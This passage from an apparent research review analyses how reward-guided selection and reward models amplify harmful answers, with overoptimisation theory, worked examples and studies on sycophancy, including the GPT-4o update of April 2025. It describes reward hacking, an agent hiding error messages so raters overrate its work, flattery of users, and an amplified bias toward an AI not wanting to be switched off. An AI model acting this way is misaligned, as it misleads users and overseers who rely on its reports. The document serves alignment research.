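Whether SMC favours harmful openings depends on how the reward model scores incomplete text. Most reward models are trained on complete answers, and *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that such a model may assign arbitrary rewards to partial ones, because the training comparisons only constrain the scores of finished answers. One remedy is to train on partial answers, giving each the "preferred" or "rejected" label of the full text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) argues that this label may describe the continuation more than the opening,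 because a data set usually holds only one or a few continuations of each opening. It finds that reward models used in this way may prefer openings whose continuations are poor.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) offers more favourable evidence. It compared partial and final rewards on 50 prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness data set, using answers from Llama-3.1-8B and one reward model. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third, so late partial scores predicted the final score well. The first partial score accounted for only about a quarter of the final score's variance. Early resampling also has the most influence on which answers survive, and an honest opening lost at the first block leaves no copies to extend at the third.

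Overconfidence makes early losses more likely. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that two scorers of partial mathematical solutions were overconfident, the weaker one more so, and that this made the sampler commit too early. A later correction may not help with harmful answers. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues restore variety after resampling by proposing new endings for duplicated partial answers. They accept or reject each ending based partly on estimates of how well the text will continue. They apply this step only to duplicates with low reward, so it would not change a high-scoring falsehood or its copies.

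SMC could therefore plausibly amplify a persuasive harm more than best-of-N allows with the same N. This is an inference from the algorithm and from tests on mathematics and general preference data. A direct test would compare how often both methods produce harmful answers with the same base model and reward model.

### Overoptimisation curves and where to stop

If stronger selection eventually does damage, a developer needs to know where to stop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard way to study this. A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment and supplies the preferences used to train a proxy reward model. As optimisation against the proxy gets stronger, the gold score first rises and then falls.

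Khalaf and colleagues apply the idea to methods that select among sampled answers. They define inference-time reward hacking as the case where a setting such as N or λ has a hacking threshold, past which true reward falls while proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model keep rising. They compare the cause to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring answer in a large batch is likely to have a score that is too high.

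Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the threshold using answers that have both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and solves for the setting at which a slight increase would no longer change the average true reward. For soft best-of-N, this is the λ at which true reward and proxy quantile have zero covariance among the selected answers. In the vaccine example, if a sound answer has true reward 1 and a harmful one 0, best-of-N has an average true reward of 0.98^N − 0.10^N. This peaks at N = 2.07, which HedgeTune would round to 2.

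Khalaf and colleagues designed their first experiment so that reward hacking would occur. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. Even when only the top 5% of answers were affected, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

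In the second experiment, the errors arose from training. The base model was Pythia-1.4B after instruction tuning but before any preference training, and the gold model was trained on human preferences. The proxies were much smaller models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's choices, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were corrupted. In runs where hacking appeared, choosing the right N or λ avoided the decline. The best setting was λ = 0, which is the base model, when proxy and gold disagreed throughout.

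HedgeTune needs true scores for calibration, and in this experiment they came from a "gold" reward model. If the gold model scored flattery as highly as the proxy did, more flattery would never lower the gold score, and HedgeTune would let it increase. Calibrating against a single average also misses a rare harm that lowers the average less than a general improvement in quality raises it.

Softer selection has also had only partial success outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. With 75 candidates per decision, moderately soft selection gave better outcomes than always taking the highest-scoring candidate, but no single degree of softness was best on both of the study's measures under every type of error. An alternative is to lower the scores of unusual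 answers before choosing, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does with a penalty for uncertainty.

### Heavy tails and correlated errors

Kwa and colleagues ask when optimising an imperfect reward leads to good outcomes. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the reward model's error. The outcome depends first on how quickly very large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. If the error is light-tailed, as with a Gaussian, P(X > x) shrinks at least as fast as some exponential.

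If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Raising the combined probability of all answers with reward above a large number t to c/t produces such a policy. These answers add at least about c to the average reward, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The policy behaves like the base model almost all the time, so when the extreme rewards come from error and V is light-tailed, its true utility is no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the rule that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. An exponential tilt does not exist in this case, because Z, the average of exp(λr), is infinite for every positive λ. A real language model's rewards are bounded, so Z is finite, but a few extreme scores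 could still dominate it.

The reassuring theorem applies when X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. True utility then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for chat-model text were roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also suggest a light tail, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a KL divergence of more than 13 nats (units of natural logarithm). The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward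 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

Independence matters more for harmful answers. Suppose the error is independent of both true utility and harm, and light-tailed enough for the averages to be finite. Then

E₀[exp(λ(V + X)) | harmful] = E₀[exp(λV) | harmful] × E₀[exp(λX)],

and the same holds for harmless answers. The error term cancels from the ratio m₁/m₀, so at any λ the tilt changes the odds of harm exactly as it would with a perfect reward. Best-of-N has no such exact cancellation, since noise changes the ranks. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for selecting every answer above a score threshold: if the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, then as the threshold rises, average utility returns to the base model's level. Selection is then useless, but it does not favour bad answers.

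The cancellation fails when the error is correlated with harm. If the reward model overrates harmful answers by δ points and makes no other mistake, the error multiplies their odds by exp(λδ). Suppose the vaccine falsehood should score −3 but scores +1, so δ is 4. At λ = 2, a correct reward would cut its probability from 2% to less than 0.01%, while the actual reward raises it to 14.4%. Errors here never exceed four points, so their distribution has a very light tail, but the falsehood's probability still approaches 100% as λ grows.

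Selecting for high scores can stop improving true utility even when the errors are unbiased at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility V is a standard Gaussian and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4. Almost all of the highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. The paper states that the true utility of the selected answers tends to 0. A direct calculation gives 1, the upper end of the range where errors occur. In either case utility stops growing, whereas independent errors would let it grow without limit.

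Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models' errors are probably not independent of utility. The reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton had observed overoptimisation, and dependence between error and utility would reconcile the two findings. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, including heavy tails that their search missed or that exist only in the reward models Gao and colleagues used. The shape of the overall score distribution cannot show whether a reward model overrates a particular kind of harmful answer, because a class that makes up 2% of answers can be badly overrated without visibly changing that shape. Comparing the scores of harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt is a more direct test.

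## Why would a reward model score harmful answers highly?

A reward model can overrate harmful answers for three reasons. The raters who supply its training comparisons may like the harmful feature or miss errors in the answers. The reward model may have learned the same falsehoods as the base model during pretraining. Or the reward may measure quality but not harm, and the base model may happen to write its harmful answers better than its harmless ones. These causes can occur together, but they affect the scores differently, so a test that detects one can miss another.

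### When raters prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy back to the raters' choices. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds with which raters choose the agreeing answer:

B = E[log(P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁ | x))],

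where y₁ is a random agreeing answer from the base model and y₀ a random correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀). Averaging over all mixed pairs gives the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of correcting ones, so B equals the reward gap. This holds if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them exactly.

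A mild preference among raters can produce a model that agrees with the user more often than not. Suppose that in every mixed pair, raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time. Those odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.41, so a tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^λ. If 20% of the base model's answers agree with the user, that share rises to 36% at λ = 2 and 56% at λ = 4.

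Winning most mixed pairs does not guarantee a positive reward gap, however. A win rate can't fall below zero, but log-odds have no lower limit, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win any share of mixed pairs below 100% and still have a lower mean reward. For example, suppose that 80% of agreeing answers are polite and beat any correction 70% of the time, while the other 20% endorse something reckless and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 56% of mixed pairs, but the reward gap B is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (−4.60), or −0.24.

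As in the vaccine example, the negative gap predicts only the effect of a weak tilt. If corrections all have reward 0, agreement becomes less common only when λ is below about 0.12. At λ = 1, the win rate is a better guide than the reward gap. The multiplier exp(r) is then the odds that agreement beats a correction. These odds average 0.8 × 2.33 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 1.87, so agreement rises from 20% to 32%. More generally, if corrections all score alike and agreement wins more than half of mixed pairs on average, a tilt at λ = 1 makes agreement more common, because the average odds are at least as large as the odds at the average win rate, which are above 1.

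Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. It gives every answer a single score, which rules out cycles in which raters prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer example with such a cycle, where B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also bound the damage:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

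where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of three percentage points, B must exceed 0.33 before the bound guarantees a positive gap. That corresponds to agreement winning about 58% of the time in every mixed pair.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement to a correct answer because it feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Raters may also share the user's misconception and mark the agreeing answer as correct. If this second explanation is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The paper conjectures this but doesn't test it. A data set with equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a debate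 would not remove the bias, since raters could favour agreement with whichever side the user takes.

### When raters cannot see the error

Raters who want accurate answers can still reward inaccurate ones if they can't check them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did. The rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever outcome has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard reward learning doesn't account for what the rater can't see, so the learned reward measures how good the outcome looks to the rater.

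Suppose a parent asks for evidence that a vaccine is safe, and the base model either cites a study or admits that it can't name one. Raters would value a genuine citation at 2, a fabricated one at −3 and the admission at 0, but they have no time to look anything up. If they believe that a fraction q of citations are fabricated, they score every citation 2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q. At q = 10% that score is 1.5, so a tilt at λ = 2 multiplies the odds of a fabricated citation, relative to an honest admission, by e^(2 × 1.5) ≈ 20. The admission scores as high as a citation only if raters believe that at least 40% of citations are fabricated. Because genuine and fabricated citations always get the same score, no tilt changes the ratio between them.

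The rater's estimate of q may also be far from the true rate. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaved would estimate its average performance correctly, even without seeing anything. In the example, if the base model fabricated 80% of its citations and raters knew it, citations would score −2, and the tilt would suppress them all, including the genuine ones.

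Lang and colleagues name two faults that can result. In deceptive inflation, the system's behaviour leads the rater to overestimate its results by more, and its learned reward rises. In overjustification, the system reduces the rater's tendency to underestimate it, but makes the true result worse in the process. Their main theorem compares the behaviour that is best under the learned reward with the truly best behaviour. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, and what happened completely determines what the rater sees, the first must show at least one of the two faults.

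In an example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. If the rater thinks concealment is unlikely enough, the agent earns the highest learned reward by hiding errors. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. An overly sceptical rater then gives more reward to an agent that prints a long log of its success, even though the rater dislikes reading it. A similar case would be an answer padded with unnecessary working to reassure a doubtful reader.

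In experiments with simulated raters, the learned behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted in the first example, and in all but four settings in the second. When the learning procedure accounted for the rater's beliefs, it found the truly best behaviour in three of four test settings where the standard method had failed. In the fourth, the comparisons didn't contain enough information to identify the true values. These were tiny simulated tasks with no language model, so the results confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it affects real reward models.

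### When the reward model shares the base model's pretraining

Even careful raters may not remove every error from a reward model, because it doesn't learn from their comparisons alone. Developers usually build a reward model by further training a pretrained language model on preference data. If the base model comes from the same pretrained model, or from one trained on similar text, the base model and the reward model may have learned the same falsehoods.

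A simple idealisation shows how this could affect the tilt. Suppose the reward is u(y) + a log p₀(y), where u reflects the raters' judgments and the second term gives extra credit to answers that the base model already finds likely. The tilted distribution is then proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 + aλ) exp(λu(y)).

Suppose again that a base model favours a wrong treaty date by 3 to 1, and that the raters don't know the date either. With a = 0.5 and λ = 2, those odds rise to 9 to 1. If the base model usually gave the right date, the same term would make that date more likely. Shared beliefs of this kind therefore reinforce errors that the base model already makes often. The persuasive falsehood in the vaccine example was rare in the base model and became more common because it scored highly.

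Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide good evidence that pretraining influences reward models. They studied ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored a large set of one-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love", with differences of medium size. On average, five of the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. For Llama-based models, 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement.

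The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that smaller Gemma and Llama models assigned to these words, including versions that had only been pretrained. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, using the same preference data and settings. In one run, with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but levelled off about a third of the way through training. More data helped, and roughly 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to offset the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also retained a large gap, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

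Because the preference data were identical, this is strong evidence that pretraining affects reward scores, but only indirect evidence of shared false beliefs. Preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't a factual error, and most of the tests used one-word answers. The design also measures differences between model families, so it would miss a misconception common to Gemma and Llama. A direct test would collect false claims that a base model makes confidently, train reward models from that family and others on the same comparisons, then check whether the same-family reward models score those claims higher.

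### When harmful answers are better written

A reward model can also promote harm without any preference for it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a high-quality answer and 0 for any other, where quality means clarity, relevance and detail. The base model gives harmful answers 10% of the time. Of those, 60% are high-quality, compared with 20% of harmless answers. The mean multipliers are

m₁ = 0.6 exp(λ) + 0.4 for harmful answers,
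m₀ = 0.2 exp(λ) + 0.8 for harmless answers.

At λ = 2, m₁ is 4.83 and m₀ is 2.28, so the odds of harm rise from 1/9 to 0.236, and 19% of answers are harmful. As λ grows, m₁/m₀ approaches 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the odds approach 1/3 and the harmful share can never exceed 25%, which is the proportion of high-quality answers that are harmful. Best-of-16 reaches 24.8% if it breaks ties at random. If high-quality answers were equally common among harmful and harmless answers, the harmful share would stay at 10% at any optimization strength.

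Harm can still rise if the reward model dislikes it. The right-hand column below shows what happens if every harmful answer loses 0.2 points.

| Tilt strength λ | Harm when reward ignores it | Harm with a 0.2-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 19.1% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 23.9% | 12.4% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 6.3% |

With the penalty, a harmful answer always scores below a harmless one of equal quality, but harmful answers still have a higher mean reward, 0.4 compared with 0.2. Harm stays above its original level until λ reaches about 5.4. A high-quality harmless answer now gets the highest reward, so a very strong tilt removes the harm.

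Harm and quality could be linked in several ways. For example, a persuasive answer packed with specific claims may read well but also contain more errors because it makes more claims. The mixed-pair statistic can't distinguish this from raters preferring harmful answers. If B is defined over harmful and harmless answers instead of agreement and correction, it equals 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in the version without a penalty, even though the raters are indifferent to harm.

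In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated the effect by fine-tuning a language model so that its biased answers were also its better ones. The bias was a harmless marker, the word "AI". They trained a reward model on comparisons between the model's answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers (best-of-16) then raised the share of biased answers from 45.4% to 97.2%. In other experiments, best-of-N also amplified all nine of the more serious biases that replaced the marker, including sexism, brand promotion and an AI's preference not to be switched off.

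The bias also increased when Hahm and colleagues used four outside reward models that penalized the marker to select answers from another fine-tuned model. The increase depended on answer quality. When biased answers were only slightly better than unbiased ones, best-of-16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but when the two kinds were about equally good, the share didn't rise. The researchers leave open whether ordinary training produces such a link between bias and quality.

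This kind of correlation can also become a real preference in the reward model. GPT-4.1, the language model used as the rater, chose the version without the marker in 79.4% of pairs with otherwise similar content. In the training comparisons, however, answers with the marker were usually better, so they beat answers without it in 41% of pairs and lost to them in only 0.1%. Human raters showed the same pattern. The resulting reward model scored the version with the marker higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. It had learned to reward a feature that its rater usually chose against, because the comparisons recorded only which answer won.

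### Which evidence shows amplification

Researchers test in three ways whether a reward model favours a harmful behaviour. Edited answer pairs are the weakest predictor of what a tilt or best-of-N will do, balanced sets of candidates are better, and selection from natural samples is the strongest.

An edited pair contains two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature of interest. This isolates the feature's effect on the score, but it also removes any link between the feature and quality in the base model's own answers. Edited pairs can therefore give the wrong answer about whether the base model's answers with the feature score higher than those without it. In the test by Hahm and colleagues, the outside reward model Skywork-Reward gave edited answers an average of 3.2 with the marker and 7.7 without it. It gave answers sampled from the fine-tuned model an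 average of −6.3 with the marker and −37.4 without it. The other three outside reward models showed the same reversal.

Balanced candidate sets contain equal numbers of answers showing each behaviour, and the quality of those answers can vary. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers under instructions to endorse the user's false belief and 64 under instructions to correct it, then compared the average scores. This method provides enough examples of both behaviours even if one is rare, but it fixes the frequency of agreement at 50%. The effect of a weak tilt towards higher reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base frequency of agreement, so the same reward gap has about 13 times as much effect at 50% as at 2%. The instructions may also produce more blatant flattery or more thorough corrections than the base model would write without them, and either would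 change the gap.

Selection from natural samples avoids both problems. A researcher draws answers from the base model, applies the tilt or best-of-N, and counts the behaviour before and after. The count reflects the base rate, any link with quality and the highest scores in each group, so this is the only one of the three tests that can show amplification from a real base distribution. The best-of-N experiment by Shapira and colleagues qualifies because it used an ordinary base model, although the researchers had inserted the false beliefs into the prompts. Hahm and colleagues used the same procedure, but on base models they had deliberately altered.

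Natural selection tests show that a behaviour has become more common but not why, and edited pairs can help identify the cause. If the behaviour becomes more common under selection but the reward model doesn't score it higher in edited pairs, the cause is probably that the behaviour tends to appear in better answers. If the reward model favours the behaviour in both tests, it has learned to reward the behaviour itself, and the next step is to examine the raters' choices and the model from which the reward model was built.

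## Do reward models favour flattery and agreement with false beliefs?

When a user states a false belief, the reward models researchers have tested usually score a correction above agreement. On a large minority of prompts they score agreement higher, and sampling according to their scores makes agreement more common on those prompts. The size of that minority depends on the reward model, the subject and how hard the belief is to refute.

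### Early evidence from Claude 2's reward model

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) began with the human choices that reward models learn from. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness training data. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from those labels. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

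Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of the human choice, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature moved the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the human preference for agreement in these data was mild. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 56% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which would multiply the odds of agreement by 1.6 at λ = 2.

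Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They measured three forms of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user claims to like it or to have written it.
- Answer sycophancy is a change in factual accuracy when the user suggests an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as analysing a famous poem under the wrong poet's name.

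The base model was a "helpful-only" version of Claude 1.3, which was already a trained assistant. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 samples reduced both answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy. But when Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, feedback sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy increased. The two procedures started from different models and used different prompts, and either difference could explain why mimicry sycophancy fell in one case and rose in the other.

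Even when sycophancy fell below the base model's rate, the reward model may still have penalised it less than it could have. Sharma and colleagues made a "non-sycophantic" version of the same reward model by starting each dialogue with a user's request for truthful answers and an assistant's acknowledgement. Best-of-N consistently produced more sycophantic answers with the ordinary version than with this one. The network could evidently distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers better than its ordinary scores reflected.

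They also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions, grouped into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the plain corrections gave no explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 samples, chosen by a related reward model. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answers still scored higher 45% of the time. Even this comparison sets an exceptional sycophantic answer against an ordinary correction, whereas best-of-N sampling gives both kinds the same chance to produce an exceptional one.

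Human raters had similar difficulty. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access, and none of them was the user who held the misconception. They generally chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

In the last experiment, Sharma and colleagues instructed Claude 1.3 to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers from it for each misconception. They compared the answer that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest with the choice of an oracle that always picked a truthful answer if there was one. For the hardest misconceptions, the oracle's choice was sycophantic about 25% of the time, and the reward model's about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Selection still reduced sycophancy overall because the base model was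 so sycophantic to begin with.

### Agreement scores higher on 30–40% of prompts

The Claude 2 experiments concern a single private reward model from 2023. Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from a data set that Sharma and colleagues released. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, for example by asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adding, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

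Three reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored the 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and across benchmarks, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

These figures count prompts, so a reward gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 3. They also include some prompts where agreement is harmless, such as a question about the assistant's favourite colour that suggests blue.

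A larger problem is that the reward models may have been responding partly to the assertive, encouraging style of the agreeing answers, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. The model that wrote the answers was told to confirm and justify the user's view in the agreeing ones, without ever acknowledging that the user might be wrong, and to put factual accuracy first in the correcting ones. The study did not control for length or strength of sentiment.

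The best-of-N test partly addresses this concern. It used ordinary samples from another model, and sycophancy still rose on the prompts where responses instructed to agree had scored higher, and fell on the rest.

### Switching to the user's wrong answer

A reward model might favour a false answer because it cannot recognise the true one. To exclude such cases, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models multiple-choice questions and kept only the questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer and measured how often the model switched to scoring that answer highest.

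The questions came from four benchmarks. PlausibleQA has factual questions with plausible wrong answers, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, BigBench contains varied reasoning tasks, and GSM8K-MC contains school mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each reward model switched.

| Reward model | PlausibleQA | MMLU | BigBench | GSM8K-MC | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
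| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 19.5% | 21.9% | 36.5% | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 11.7% | 23.9% | 30.5% | 51.0% | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 33.6% | 34.6% | 54.5% | 59.6% | 43.1% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 75.6% | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 58.4% | 55.3% | 68.7% | 86.9% | 63.3% |

Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the general reward model benchmark RewardBench 2 at the time of the study, switched on only 11.7% of the PlausibleQA questions but on more than half of the mathematics questions. Four of the five models switched most often on mathematics. One possible reason is that the candidate answers were single statements with no working, which gave the models little to check against the user's suggestion.

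Skill at mathematics explains only part of the variation in switching rates. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a correct worked solution above an incorrect one. Skywork-Qwen-8B did so 84.9% of the time and Skywork-Llama-8B 75.2%, which fits their switching rates of 25.2% and 51.0%. But AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 81.2% and still switched on 75.6% of the mathematics questions. It also scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B but switched more often overall, so a developer can't infer a reward model's sycophancy from its general accuracy.

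Fein and colleagues also tested what happened when the user suggested the correct answer, on questions that the reward model had already ranked correctly. DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the five models, kept the correct answer on top only 60.2% of the time. Its scores must be unstable under small changes to the prompt, and this instability, rather than deference, probably explains some of the switching in the table. AllenAI-Llama-8B kept the correct answer on top 99.6% of the time, so its switching looks much more like a tendency to follow the user.

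Following the user can help when the user is right. When AllenAI-Llama-8B had ranked a wrong answer first, a correct suggestion changed its choice in 70.1% to 96.3% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Suppose it ranks the right answer first on 80% of questions without a suggestion, and correct suggestions fix 80% of its errors. A correct suggestion would then raise its accuracy to about 96%, while a wrong one would lower it to about 33%. Users would have to be right about three-quarters of the time for their suggestions not to reduce accuracy overall.

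If the base model could give only the four short answers, unlimited tilting would return the user's error exactly as often as the reward model switched to it. Real answers are longer and vary in quality, so the table shows how the reward model responds to a suggestion, but not how much tilting would amplify the error in a natural base model's answers.

Shapira and colleagues found similar rates across three reward models, while the rates in this table range from 24% to 63%. The two studies measured different quantities, but their choice of reward models may also contribute to the difference. Fein and colleagues included several close to the state of the art, and within one training recipe, increasing model size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters almost halved the switching rate. Better reward models seem to show less of this form of sycophancy, but they still show some.

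### Human raters and language-model judges

Flattery need not involve a factual error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to be more sycophantic, and then rewrote it again to be neutral. Both versions were rewrites, so rewriting itself should not favour either one. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

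People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time. Three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75–85% of the time. Four trained reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did.

Although the averages are similar, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. Two independent judges who each chose the sycophantic answer half the time would disagree on 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human votes. Even so, a reward model that chooses flattering answers about as often as people do on average may promote flattering answers that people would reject.

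The result for language-model judges matters because developers use them both to supply training comparisons and to score answers directly. Suppose a reward model learned from such a judge that the flattering version had an 80% chance of winning each comparison. The reward gap would be log 4, or 1.39, and a tilt at λ = 1 would raise the share of flattering answers from 20% to 50%. If the reward model were instead trained on choices that were evenly split in each comparison, the share would stay at 20%.

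Using AI models instead of human raters may not remove the bias towards sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by AI models, since human raters are one source of the bias. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, the AI judges favoured sycophancy more than the people did. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, also found an incentive for sycophancy in a reward fitted to AI feedback, although the models giving that feedback had written principles to guide them.

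Gaebler and colleagues defined sycophancy more strictly than the other studies. Their grader compared an answer with fresh answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checked whether the substance had changed. This separates deference from sincere agreement, which a single answer cannot do because an assistant that calls a poem excellent may be flattering the poet or giving its real judgment.

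### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in reward signals also contributed to sycophancy in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

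In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It later said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's conclusion that the changes weakened a primary reward signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the primary reward scores sycophantic answers 0.5 points lower than honest ones on average, while the user ratings score them 1 point higher. If the combined reward gives weight w to user ratings and 1 − w to the primary reward, the reward gap is

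−0.5(1 − w) + w = 1.5w − 0.5.

The gap is −0.2 when user ratings have 20% of the weight and +0.1 when they have 40%. When they have more than one-third of the weight, the combined reward favours sycophancy, even though the primary reward still penalises it and neither signal has changed.

The people who rated the responses had also written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophantic rewards. The GPT-4o case fits their conjecture but can't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once. In a passage highlighted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company listed changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and said that each had looked beneficial individually but that together they might have contributed to sycophancy.

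The checks before release had a similar weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead after favourable results from A/B tests, which compare users' responses to two versions of a product. If users like sycophantic answers, a test that relies on their approval will tend to favour a model trained on a reward with the same bias.

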